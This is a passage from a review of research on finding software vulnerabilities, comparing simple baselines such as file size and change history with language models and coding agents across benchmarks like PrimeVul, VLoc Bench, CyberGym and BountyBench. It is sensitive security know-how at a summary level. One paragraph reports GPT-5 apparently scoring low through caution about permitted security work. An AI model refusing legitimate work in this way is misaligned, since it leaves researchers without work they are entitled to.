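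All of this evidence is about ordinary bugs. Ranking the smallest files first may do worse on vulnerabilities, which also depend on whether an attacker can reach the code. But if a new ranker has not been compared with ranking by line count, its whole score could come from file length, and its users couldn't tell.

### Choosing code against analysing it

A static bug finder scans code for patterns that usually indicate mistakes, without running the code. This is a simple kind of analysis, because each warning identifies a particular problem. In 2014, Rahman and colleagues carried out an early direct test of choosing code against analysing it, by comparing defect predictors built by logistic regression with three static bug finders, FindBugs, Jlint and PMD.

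One approach produces ranked files and the other produces warnings, so the researchers compared them using the same inspection budget. They set the budget from the number of warnings a bug finder produced, gave the predictor the same budget, and compared the areas under the two cost-effectiveness curves. *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2016) describes this method and adapts it.

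Tools were scored in two ways. Under full credit, a bug counted as found if the tool flagged at least one of its lines. Under partial credit, a tool that flagged a third of the bug's lines got a third of a point.

Fu and Menzies summarise the result as no significant difference in cost-effectiveness. Rahman and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the benefits were comparable "under some accounting principles". They also found that information from defect prediction could improve some of the bug finders, which suggests the two approaches are partly complementary.

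The amount of code read was equal within each comparison but varied greatly between tools. Ray and colleagues list the number of warnings for five Apache Software Foundation projects. For Derby, a database of 420,000 to 630,000 lines, FindBugs gave about 1,600 warnings per release and PMD gave at least 140,000. If each warning means reading one line, the FindBugs comparison covered well under 1% of the code and the PMD comparison covered about 30%.

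The scoring also favours the predictor, because full credit assumes that a programmer who looks at one line of a bug will recognise it. This sets the chance of recognition in the first section's formula to 1. That is reasonable when the programmer has a warning that describes the problem, but one who has only a list of risky files may well miss the bug.

In a master's thesis, *WarningsGuru*, Quérel (2017) criticised the comparison for its complicated budgeting and for covering only 34 versions of the software. In a larger test, Quérel modelled which of more than 45,000 changes in eight projects introduced bugs. Features of the change, such as lines added and developer experience, explained 19.5% of the deviance, static warnings explained 13.4%, and both together explained 22.0%. The percentage of deviance explained measures how much of the variation a model accounts for. Quérel concluded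 that the warnings were largely redundant.

That result makes choosing look better than analysis, but Quérel didn't account for how much code has to be read, which is also the weakness of accuracy and ROC area. Doubling the lines added raised the odds of a bug by 44%, which usually doesn't make up for having twice as many new lines to check. The warnings model was also flawed, because its strongest single predictor was whether the program had failed to build, which has little to do with what a static tool recognised.

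Static bug finders are also a weak form of analysis. Quérel cites a 2013 study by Couto and colleagues in which FindBugs would have raised a warning for only 33 of 280 changes that fixed bugs. A tie between defect prediction and such limited tools is little evidence of how choosing where to look would compare with an analyser that could recognise most kinds of bug.

### Baselines for a new ranker

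Any new ranker should face four simple ones, with the same budget and the same rule for credit.

A ranking should first be compared with random order, using the average and spread of many shuffles. If a program has ten known vulnerabilities, a single shuffle can put three of them near the top by luck.

The second baseline ranks files by size, both largest first and smallest first. Largest-first is harder to beat when the budget is measured in files, and smallest-first is usually harder when it is measured in lines. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing against both. A ranker that beats only the weaker one may have learned little more than which files are long.

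The third baseline sorts files by how often developers have edited them recently. It requires only the project's version history, and Arisholm and colleagues' process models show how much that history can contribute. This baseline is weaker for vulnerabilities in code that nobody has edited for years.

The last baseline, past bugs, sorts files by how many fixes they have already needed. In Quérel's data, a change that fixed one bug had about 1.5 times the odds of introducing another. At Mozilla, past security fixes were a strong sign of more to come, but nearly half of the components that needed a security fix in 2007 had never had one before. Sorting by past security fixes leaves all of those components tied for last place with roughly 10,000 others.

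## Do language models rank code better than the old predictors?

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* that language models and the old predictors tied at ranking code. A language model ought to do better, because it can follow a function's logic and notice a missing check, which no count of lines or changes can do.

### Language models against 23 simple counts

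The test used PrimeVul, a public collection of 224,533 C and C++ functions from 755 open-source projects, of which 6,062 (2.7%) contain a vulnerability. The test functions come from later changes than the training functions, which avoids the random splits that inflated the scores of many earlier predictors.

The language models were compared with a classifier that used only 23 numbers about each function, such as how many loops, return statements, local variables and memory allocations it had. A program automatically searched fifteen standard learning methods and combined the best, which took ten minutes on four processor cores. None of the numbers described a function's change history, which had predicted bugs better than code structure in both Firefox and the telecom system, so this was the weaker kind of traditional predictor.

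Weissberg and colleagues compared the old predictors with five language models built for code. UniXcoder, PDBERT and LineVul have about 125 million parameters each (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2 have about 7 billion each. The researchers fine-tuned all five, training them further on PrimeVul's labelled functions. They also tested two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, without fine-tuning and on a sample of 2,000 functions.

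| Predictor | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 23 code metrics | 20.32 | 13.80 |
| UniXcoder | 20.69 | 13.32 |
| PDBERT | 19.50 | 13.38 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 18.57 | 13.22 |
| LineVul | 18.48 | 11.68 |
| StarCoder 2 | 17.09 | 12.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.80 | 2.56 |
| GPT-4o | 5.31 | 2.50 |
| Random guessing | 4.42 | 2.33 |

F1 scores the yes-or-no verdicts. A classifier that caught a fifth of the vulnerable functions, with four false alarms for every real find, would have an F1 of 20. The last column scores the ranking, and is roughly the average precision as a reader works down the list. UniXcoder's lead in F1 is much smaller than its margin of error of 1.43. The code metrics lead slightly in the ranking score, also within the margin of error. Both rankings are nearly six times as good as random order, but still poor.

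A single metric, the number of local variables, achieved over 90% of the full metric classifier's F1. Seven others each achieved more than 75% alone, and leaving out any one metric made no significant difference. Many of these metrics increase with function length, so much of the score probably comes from length again. Both scores also count functions instead of lines, which favours ranking the longest functions first.

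### What the models relied on

Two different methods can get the same score, so Weissberg and colleagues ran four tests to find out whether the language models were using largely the same information as the metrics.

The first test was whether the models had access to the information in the metrics. A fine-tuned model converts a function into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer turns the embedding into a verdict. A linear regression could recover most of the metrics from the embeddings. For the size of the syntax tree (the structure of nested statements and expressions that a compiler builds), it achieved an R² of 0.91 with UniXcoder, meaning that it explained 91% of the variation in size. The embeddings clearly contained the information, but this doesn't show that the models used it.

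In the second test, the researchers added the 23 metrics to the embeddings and retrained the final layer. F1 changed by less than 0.14 points on average, which is less than the difference between two training runs of the same model. Since adding the metrics made so little difference and the models hadn't beaten the metrics alone, the embeddings and the metrics probably carry much the same usable information.

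In the third test, the models' verdicts tended to correlate with the metrics, and the correlation was stronger for metrics that were easy to recover from the embeddings.

The last test was meant to show causation. For each function, the researchers took the previous and next versions from the project's history and measured how much the model's output changed (Δy). They then fitted a linear regression that predicted this change from the changes in the 23 metrics (Δs), and calculated

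R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − mean of Δy)²

An R² of 1 would mean that the metrics account for all the variation in a model's output. R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, and close to 0 for the two largest models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2.

I would not call this causation, because real edits change both a function's metrics and what it does. A developer who adds a length check adds an "if" statement, and a model that based its predictions on what the code does would also change its prediction.

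A cleaner test would change the code's metrics without changing its meaning, but the researchers avoided artificial edits because models can behave oddly on unnatural code. They acknowledge that a hidden factor affecting both metrics and verdicts would make their estimate too high.

Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the two largest models relied on other simple features, since real analysis should have produced better scores. That is plausible, but the test may have held the scores down. They also point out that many benchmark vulnerabilities are impossible to recognise from the function alone. For example, if a caller in another file passes the wrong length, an excellent analyst who sees only one function may do no better than a count of its variables.

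### Newer models

Only the small fine-tuned models tied with the metrics. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o scored far below the metrics, but both are old models, neither was fine-tuned for the task, and their sample contained only about 50 vulnerable functions. None of the seven models could open a second file or run the program.

*TREAT* (2025), a set of reliability tests for code models, reports much higher PrimeVul scores for newer models, with an F1 of 73.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69.2 for GPT-5. These can't be compared with the earlier scores of about 20, because the mix of functions was different. Sonnet 4's F1 and its accuracy of 69.5% are possible together only if at least 43% of the test functions were vulnerable. If half were vulnerable, flagging every function would give an F1 of 66.7.

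*TREAT* also tested models on vulnerable functions paired with their patched versions. This is a better test of analysis because the two versions often differ by only a few lines and so have nearly the same metrics. GPT-4.1 labelled both versions correctly in 90.8% of pairs, though results varied sharply between models. Code metrics can't easily explain a score that high, but memorisation might, since the patches are public and could have been in the training data.

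*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, but it studied cognitive heuristics in the models' judgements. We found no study that repeats the full comparison between metrics and a language model using a model from 2026.

Some evidence suggests that language models now do worse on longer files. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested several tools on whole projects, and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code had the highest recall and precision. The vulnerabilities they missed tended to be in longer files than the ones they found. A tool that flagged code mainly for being long would show the opposite pattern.

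### Agents against classical rankers

An agent is a language model that opens files and runs searches in a loop, using each result to choose its next step. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with five rankers that use no language model. Each method received the text of 105 issues, such as bug reports, from three Python projects, and had to name the files that developers changed to resolve each one.

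One of the rankers was BM25, a standard search formula that scores files by the words they share with the issue. Another, learning-to-rank, combined text matching with file length and how recently and how often developers had changed each file, so it included two of the simple baselines from the previous section. The table gives the F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each group of issues.

| Issues | BM25 | Learning-to-rank | Haiku 4.5, no file access | Haiku 4.5 agent | Codex agent |
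|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible, 2020 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Ansible, 2025 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Ansible, 2026 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Open Library | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| qutebrowser | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did worse than both rankers on every group when it had no access to the files, but beat both on every group when it ran as an agent. Codex, which ran the larger GPT-6.1-Terra, did better still. Haiku's results are unlikely to come from memory, since all the 2026 issues are newer than its training data. Fattha and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to letting the model explore over many turns. Adding specialised tools and extra agents made little difference.

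The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the agents and the rankers. A ranker had to return the same number of files for every issue in a group, while an agent could return two files for one issue and seven for another. The Haiku agent also processed about 850,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per issue, while the rankers needed almost no computation.

For vulnerability discovery, the bigger limitation is that the issue text describes what is wrong. The agents were good at following a description to the right code, but someone looking for an unknown vulnerability has no description. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) found that programs were easier to repair, and the total cost was lower, when a language model chose the relevant files than when fixed rules did. This result has the same limitation, because repair starts with a bug that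 somebody already knows about.

### Why unchanged files flatter a predictor

Defect prediction is closer to vulnerability discovery, because the predictor gets no description of the bug. *From Illusion to Insight* (Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues, 2025) studied consecutive releases of six Java projects. The task was to predict which files in the newer release were defective.

Most files keep the same label, defective or clean, from one release to the next. In Lucene, a search library, 24% of the files in the newer release were identical to the old ones, and another 68% had changed without becoming defective or being fixed. The researchers therefore tried a rule, with no learning involved, that gives every file its previous label and labels every new file clean. On Lucene the rule had an F1 of 0.74, against 0.72 for each of the two best trained predictors. Across all six projects, no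 trained predictor beat it by more than about 0.02.

A team doesn't need a predictor to find files it already knows are defective. The useful predictions are about clean files that have become defective, and Lucene had only 25 of those among 1,337 files. When Hesamolhokama and colleagues gave language models only the edits and each file's previous label, the best model had an overall F1 of 0.70 but missed all 25.

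In a later setup, some models debated whether an edit had introduced a defect, and another model judged the debate. This method flagged many more of the newly defective files, but also many files that were still clean.

| Project | Newly defective files flagged | Still-clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lucene | 52% | 28% |
| Groovy | 50% | 44% |
| Derby | 32% | 33% |
| HBase | 29% | 25% |
| JRuby | 40% | 39% |
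| Camel | 30% | 24% |

Flagging changed files at random would make the two columns equal on average, and in most projects they are nearly equal. Only Lucene has a large gap, and the researchers used Lucene to choose one of 52 combinations of models. A second round of debate helped on Derby (74% against 47%) and JRuby (67% against 49%), but on Groovy the models then flagged clean files more often than defective ones.

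This is weak evidence that the models could tell which edits were dangerous. The candidates for the debate were mostly small or cheap 2025 models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so we can infer little from the result about the frontier models of late 2026. The problem with unchanged files applies to any model, however strong, if the test lets it see old labels.

### What a ranked list does for an agent

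Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, measured how ranking affects a search for real vulnerabilities. Their system looks for logic vulnerabilities, where the code runs as written but allows something it shouldn't, such as letting a read-only user change a setting. They tested it on 35 C and C++ projects, each with one known vulnerability.

Antaeus first filters the functions, then has a language model rank the rest by relevance to security. Across two searches, one for each type of flaw, this cut the number of functions to analyse from 186,859 to 6,112, about 31-fold, and kept all 35 vulnerable functions. That is impressive next to the older methods, but 28 of the vulnerabilities came from an existing dataset, and some of those may have been in the models' training data. The other seven became public after the training data ended. The evaluation compared Antaeus only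 with other uses of language models, so it doesn't show how many vulnerable functions a ranking by size or change history would have kept.

The researchers also ran ordinary agents with and without the ranked list, three times each.

| Agent | Found without the list | Found with the list | Average per run, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 35 | 13 of 35 | 2.3 and 6.3 |
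| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 4.0 and 3.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 0 and 0 |

The totals count a vulnerability as found if any of the three runs found it. The averages per run, calculated from the published results for each project, are less favourable to the list. Opus 4.8 found slightly fewer vulnerabilities on average with the list than without it.

Opus 4.7's improvement is partly due to a weak baseline. For 28 of the 35 projects, at least one of its three runs without the list produced no false alarms, which suggests that one run failed or stopped early. With one run left out for each of those projects, the list still roughly doubled Opus 4.7's success rate. The list also raised the average number of false alarms from 410 to 1,060.

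A better list therefore helped one model a lot and two models little or not at all. Opus 4.8 may already have been choosing functions well, or it may not have used much of the list. Armillotta and colleagues note that the agents examined only some of the functions even when they had the ranking.

The results for analysis are clearer. When Opus 4.7 examined every function on the list in isolation, it found 9 of the 35 vulnerabilities. With the rest of Antaeus, which mainly adds information about the surrounding code and the project's purpose, it found 20. GPT-5.4 went from 8 to 14. The models examined the same functions in both conditions, so the gain came from better analysis. The chance of examining the vulnerable code, in the first section's formula, was already 1, so the 15 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.7 still missed were all failures of analysis. Logic vulnerabilities may be an extreme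 case, since recognising one often depends on rules that don't appear in the function.

### The comparison nobody seems to have published

A direct test would have a frontier model and the simple baselines rank code from the same codebases, then count the vulnerabilities in the code each ranked highest, with the same inspection budget for all. Searches of the preprint literature found no such test against code size or change history, even though Anthropic's own vulnerability searches start by having the model rate files from 1 to 5.

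The closest example is a ranker described by Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026) in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses*. They had a language model write reports on what caused past vulnerabilities. Analysts and a model then used these reports to identify the kinds of files, functions and data structures that tend to contain vulnerabilities. The finished ranker applies those categories without a language model.

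On 108 CVEs from a separate dataset, it beat random order, ranking by complexity and ranking by the density of static-analysis warnings when each method could select the same number of functions. The advantage was moderate to large, between 0.60 and 1.03 standard deviations. As with the dependency names in Windows Vista, knowing what code does was more useful than knowing how complicated it is. But the baselines didn't include file size, change history or a frontier model's own ranking.

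Kawakoya and colleagues also gave an agent these categories along with a list of typical flaws. The share of cases in which it reported a relevant problem in the vulnerable function rose by 5.3 percentage points, and by 15 points in files of 1,500 to 4,999 lines. They measured this only once. The agent also received the advice about where to look and what to look for together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

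Broader reviews of the field barely cover ranking. Only three of the 23 studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed were about predicting which code is vulnerable. One of those assessed components of a Windows software kit, and another ranked static-analysis warnings. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 50,000 sources to rate how well language models discover, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. They include choosing targets only as part of their highest level of autonomy, because they rate tasks whose individual results someone can check. A researcher can check a reported vulnerability by reproducing it, but can check a file's low rank only by searching the file thoroughly, and even that search may miss a flaw.

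## How hard is it to find the vulnerable file, and how much do location hints help?

Most tests of language models on vulnerabilities don't measure whether the model looked in the right place. Some ask whether a single given function is vulnerable. Others let an agent search a whole project but score only the attack or fix it produces. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, scored how well models name the files that hold the flaw. The best of the 27 models they tested did this poorly, although the test left very little room for searching.

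### Naming the right files

The VLoc Bench benchmark has 500 tasks from 290 open-source repositories. Each task comes from a public security advisory that links to the fix. The agent receives all the files in the repository as they were just before the fix. It also receives the description of one class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, such as including a user's text in a web page without making it safe. The description of a class is the same for every project, so the agent knows what kind of flaw to look for but has no clue specific to this code. It can use up to 15 read-only commands to list files, search for words and read code. It then names the files it considers vulnerable, or reports that it found none.

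The right answer is the set of source files that developers changed in the fix, leaving out tests and documentation. The median task has three such files. Each task gets a score called File F1:

File F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall count files here, as they did for the defect predictors. If the fix changed two files and the agent named one of them and two other files, precision would be 1/3, recall 1/2 and File F1 0.4. Priyanshu and colleagues averaged File F1 over all tasks and three runs.

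GPT-5.5 came first, scoring 0.229 at its highest effort setting. It named exactly the right files in 10% of tasks, at least one right file in another 26%, only wrong files in 48%, and no files in 16%. In 38.4% of tasks, none of the 27 models named a single right file.

Semgrep, a static bug finder, scored 0.086, better than GPT-5 (0.048) and all the small models without special training. The only other systems compared were three more static tools, so it is unclear how well a ranking by file size or change history would have done.

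Surprisingly, Antares-3B came second with a score of 0.223, almost the same as GPT-5.5. It has only 3 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) started with an IBM model that scored 0.000 on the benchmark and trained it in two stages. They first trained it to imitate examples of security reasoning and of searching code through a terminal. They then had it carry out complete searches of vulnerable repositories and rewarded it for naming the right files. A task costs about 0.2 cents with Antares-3B and 28 cents with GPT-5.5.

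The near tie suggests that special training can give a cheap model much of a frontier model's skill at picking files, at least when both have only 15 commands. But the same Cisco team built the benchmark and Antares, and trained Antares on exactly this kind of task, while GPT-5.5 had only the instructions. Antares-3B probably learned more than the benchmark's format, since it came close to a 4-billion-parameter model trained for general code search on a separate test of that task.

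### The same code after the fix

Priyanshu and colleagues also gave each agent the same instructions with a version of the repository in which developers had fixed the vulnerability. The correct response was to name no files. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort did this in 27.9% of cases and Antares-3B in 3.4%.

A model that never names a file scores 100% on this half of the test, as one of IBM's untrained models did. Comparing how often each model named no file before and after the fix is more informative than this score.

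| Model | File F1 | Named no file, before the fix | Named no file, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 | 16% | 28% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 2% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 29% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.091 | 70% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.012 | 76% | 75% |

The "before" figures come from the benchmark's breakdown of failures, which doesn't include GPT-5.5's effort setting. At the default setting, GPT-5.5 named no file in 19% of patched repositories, so the true difference may be only a few points.

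A model that had recognised the flaw should stop reporting it once it is gone. GLM-5.2 often did, but most of the others gave nearly the same answers. They seem to have named files that looked relevant to the weakness class, whether or not the flaw was there, which is closer to ranking code than to analysing it. Antares's training probably contributed, since it used vulnerable repositories, where naming no files could never earn a reward.

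Some of these reports may have been correct. A patched repository can contain other flaws of the same class, and the benchmark counts any report of those flaws as an error.

### What made searches fail

Repository size mattered most. Averaged over all models, File F1 was 0.598 for repositories under 100 kilobytes and 0.058 for those over 10 megabytes. Some of that difference is luck, because a blind guess is far more likely to be right in a project with five files than in one with five thousand.

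Priyanshu and colleagues looked for other causes by fitting a regression to about 40,000 scores, one for each model, task and run. They used lasso regression, which shrinks weak effects towards zero, with 52 features of the repository and the vulnerability, such as folder depth, programming ecosystem and the severity of the flaw. The strongest predictor was the share of all code in the five largest files, and models did better when that share was higher. Severity and the kind of weakness made almost no difference. Together, the 52 features explained only 19% of the variation in scores, so most of what makes a task hard remains unidentified.

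Adding 15 facts about the models raised this to 24%, and repository structure carried 4.5 times as much weight as the category of model. The choice of model still matters, since GPT-5.5 scored nearly five times as high as GPT-5. The added facts were each model's size, category and family, which can hardly distinguish these two models.

The researchers also sorted about 38,500 imperfect runs by how they ended. In 32%, the agent used 13 or more of its 15 commands and named no files. In 27% it named only wrong files, and in 17% it gave up after three commands or fewer. Giving up early was mostly a problem with small models. GPT-5.5 never did, and it failed most often by naming wrong files.

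This sorting used only the number of commands and the final answer, so it can't separate skill at choosing where to look from skill at analysing code. An agent that names the wrong file may never have opened the right one, or may have read it without noticing the vulnerability. A later section covers DeepBinary, which is relevant to this question.

### Why the scores are probably too low

Fifteen commands is a tight limit. One of the easiest tasks has a small repository and a single vulnerable file, and GPT-5.5 still used all 15 commands before it gave the right answer. Across the 27 models, those that used more commands tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72), and the strongest models came close to the limit. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let agents work for up to 90 minutes on each vulnerability, and GPT-5.5 made between 170 and 300 tool calls per task on average,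 depending on the software.

The answer key contains only the files that developers changed to fix one vulnerability, so an agent gets no credit for finding a different, genuine flaw. A fix can also change files that never contained the flaw, so an agent that names only the vulnerable file loses marks for omitting the others.

Safety refusals distort both halves of the test, because a model that declines to look for vulnerabilities scores zero on the code before the fix and full marks on the code after it. GPT-5's score was less than half that of the smaller GPT-5 Mini, and Priyanshu and colleagues suspect this is partly because GPT-5 is cautious about security work.

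The benchmark also covers a limited set of models. The team left out Anthropic's models because one pass through the tasks would have cost over $600 at Claude Opus 4.8's price. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and the benchmark includes no models from late 2026.

GPT-5.5 may have been trained on text about most of these vulnerabilities, which could have raised its score. Its training data runs to December 2025, and only 21 of the 500 advisories date from 2026. Even so, the score of 0.229 is best seen as a low estimate of what a current frontier agent could do with a normal budget.

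### What different benchmarks reveal

Other benchmarks reveal either more or less about the flaw before the search starts. Some use an information ladder, in which the agent attempts the same tasks several times with more information each time. The change in score between steps should measure how much the added information helped.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind, in which the agent gets more information at each level. It covers 1,507 vulnerabilities that Google's fuzzing service found in 188 projects, mostly written in C and C++. The agent must produce an input that crashes the program before the fix but not after it. At level 0 it gets only the code. Level 1 adds a description, typically about 24 words long, which can include the flaw's cause, type and approximate location. Level 2 adds the stack trace of the crash, with function names and line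 numbers, and level 3 adds the fix.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 vulnerabilities in 25 systems, all of which had earned their finders a reward, or bug bounty. It tested agents at four levels of information. The first gives no information, and the next three add the weakness class, then the title of the bounty report, and finally the whole report. Each of eight agents had up to three attempts at every task.

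*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently, describing each vulnerability by three parts: the entry point, where outside input reaches the program; the critical operation, where the harm happens; and the path between them. In the main task, which the paper calls end-to-end detection, the agent must find all three, but it starts with the title and description of the security advisory. In three further tasks, the agent gets the correct location of one end of the path and must find the other, or gets both ends and must find the path.

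SEC-bench Pro does not compare different levels of hints. Its 344 vulnerabilities are in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run JavaScript. Lee and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for supplying descriptions and traces that can name the vulnerable function. Their own instructions leave out the exact location of the mistake but give the source paths to examine, the type of vulnerability and the kind of crash to expect. This removes much of the choice of where to look in programs with millions of lines.

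At the other extreme, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a codebase without naming any flaw. The agents had to find one, write an input that triggered it, and fix it. In a second, patch-only condition, they received the crash log and an input that triggered the flaw, and only had to write the fix.

The table lists the information each benchmark gives about the flaw. The benchmarks score different things, so only conditions within the same benchmark can be compared. In VulnGym, even those conditions are not comparable.

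| Benchmark and condition | What the agent receives about the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E, end-to-end | Nothing | GPT-5.4: 65.9% for any flaw, 22.2% for the recorded one |
| CyberGym-E2E, patch-only | Triggering input and crash log | GPT-5.4: 87.1% |
| CyberGym, level 0 | Nothing | GPT-4.1: 3.5% |
| CyberGym, level 1 | Short description | GPT-4.1: 9.4% |
| CyberGym, level 2 | Description and stack trace | Higher than level 1 |
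| CyberGym, level 3 | Description, stack trace and fix | Higher than level 1 |
| BountyBench, no information | Nothing | Eight agents: 4% on average, worth $9,700 in total |
| BountyBench, class | Weakness class | Eight agents: worth $18,705 in total |
| BountyBench, class and title | Weakness class and report title | Higher than with the class alone |
| BountyBench, full report | Whole report | Eight agents: 47% on average |
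| VLoc Bench | Weakness class | GPT-5.5: File F1 of 0.229 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Source paths, type of flaw, expected error | GPT-5.5: 58.4% |
| VulnGym, end-to-end | Advisory title and description | Best agent: 7 of 31 hard advisories |
| VulnGym, entry point given | Where the input enters | Best agent: 30% of critical operations |
| VulnGym, critical operation given | Where the harm happens | Best agent: 19% of entry points |
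| VulnGym, both given | Both ends of the path | Best agent: 36% similarity to the correct path |

The CyberGym figure for level 1 comes from Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a reimplementation of the benchmark that lists the original result for comparison. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer systems do far better. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst describes that level as saturated, meaning the top scores are now too close together to be informative. It attributes some of the remaining failures to flaws in the test, such as descriptions that don't match the fix.

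### What a higher score proves

An ideal hint would reveal only the location of the vulnerable code, raising the chance that the agent examines it to 1 and changing nothing else. Dividing the score without the hint by the score with it would then give a rough estimate of how often the agent reaches that code by itself.

Real hints give more than the file's location. Suppose an agent examines 20% of the vulnerable files in a set of tasks and recognises the flaw in 30% of those, so it finds 6% of the flaws. Given a hint that names the file and the kind of flaw, it examines every vulnerable file and, because it knows what to look for, recognises 60% of the flaws. In this invented example, the score rises tenfold, with a factor of five from location and a factor of two from the kind of flaw. An experimenter who had only the two scores could easily credit location with the whole increase.

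Any hint about a particular flaw also reveals that the flaw exists, which removes a large part of the analysis. The agent can keep reading until something looks wrong, without having to decide whether the code is sound. VLoc Bench suggests that this decision is one of the hardest parts, since most of the models in the table reported vulnerable files about as often after the flaw was fixed as before.

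BountyBench comes closest to testing separately how much it helps to know what kind of flaw to look for. When the agents also had the weakness class, the total value of the bounties they detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Single bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485, so a few extra finds could account for most of the rise. The class can also be a partial hint about location. If the flaw is a missing permission check, for example, the agent can go straight to the code that handles users' requests.

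Zhang and colleagues point out that the CWE list has fewer than 1,000 classes, so an agent without a hint could in principle try each one. That would multiply the cost by several hundred, although trying a short list of common classes would be much cheaper. Nearly all those searches would be for flaws that aren't there, and some would produce false alarms. BountyBench would catch most of these because it requires the agent to produce a working attack, but a system that only names files would have no such check.

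At level 0 of CyberGym, an agent can find a genuine vulnerability and still fail, because only the recorded one counts. The description at level 1 identifies it. Some of the rise in success rate from 3.5% at level 0 to 9.4% at level 1 may therefore come from agents knowing which vulnerability to look for, not from being better at finding vulnerabilities. For the 142 vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, successes rose only from 5 to 8.

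CyberGym-E2E shows how large this effect could be. GPT-5.4 found a way to crash the program and fixed the cause in 65.9% of tasks, but its fix also stopped the recorded crash in only 22.2%. Shi and colleagues count both outcomes as successes and explain that a project often has several vulnerabilities. A few of the fixes were shallow and may have missed the underlying flaw, but most of GPT-5.4's successes probably involved a flaw other than the recorded one. A benchmark that accepted only the recorded flaw would have marked those as failures.

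### Is finding the flaw the bottleneck?

In the first set of tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 82.3% of patch-only tasks but only 19.2% of end-to-end tasks. They attribute the gap to discovery and describe the challenge as identifying the vulnerable code in a large codebase.

The gap shows that fixing a known flaw is much easier than starting from nothing. But the patch-only agent receives both the flaw's location and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to search for the flaw, recognise it or construct that input. The gap therefore doesn't show that choosing where to look is the hard part. A paper that withheld only the location might find a much smaller gap.

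The cost limit also explains much of the gap between the end-to-end and patch-only scores. Each task had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes, and more than half of Opus 4.5's runs hit the cost limit. Without the cost limit, its end-to-end score rose from 19.2% to 34.1%. For the newer Opus 4.6, removing the cost limit raised the end-to-end score from 37.9% to 62.6% and the patch-only score from 84.1% to 85.8%. This halved the gap from 46 percentage points to 23, with the same model and no hints. A bigger budget lets an agent examine more code, but it also lets the agent think longer about each piece and make more attempts at a working input, so this result can't separate choosing where to look from analysing code either.

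In the paper's account of a typical successful run, the agent begins by searching a vulnerability description for function names and file paths, but an agent in the end-to-end condition shouldn't have had such a description. This may be a writing error. However, if some agents did receive a description, the end-to-end scores are too high.

A location hint helps much less when an agent already knows there is a flaw to fix. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, publishes results for three coding agents that had to fix vulnerabilities, either with the code change that had introduced the flaw as a hint or by locating the flaw in the whole project themselves. With the hint, each agent fixed about 88%. Without it, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 fixed 82%, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 85.7%. The two conditions had different numbers of trials, so some of this small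 difference may come from the mix of tasks. These agents could usually locate a flaw when they knew there was one to fix, but the result can't be applied to a search for unknown flaws, where an agent doesn't know whether there is one to find.

### When the hint doesn't help

Failures after a location hint are easier to interpret than successes. If an agent is told where the vulnerable code is and still can't identify the flaw, the difficulty of choosing where to look can't explain the failure.

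VulnGym provides some evidence of this. It graded its advisories by path length, and nine combinations of model and scaffold attempted the 31 in the hardest group. It also sorted 347 failures by how close the agent had come. In 215 (62%), the agent found the correct file for at least one end of the path but missed the exact lines for at least one end. It missed both files in only 93 (27%). Even when the agents received both ends, the best one produced a path only 36% similar to the correct one.

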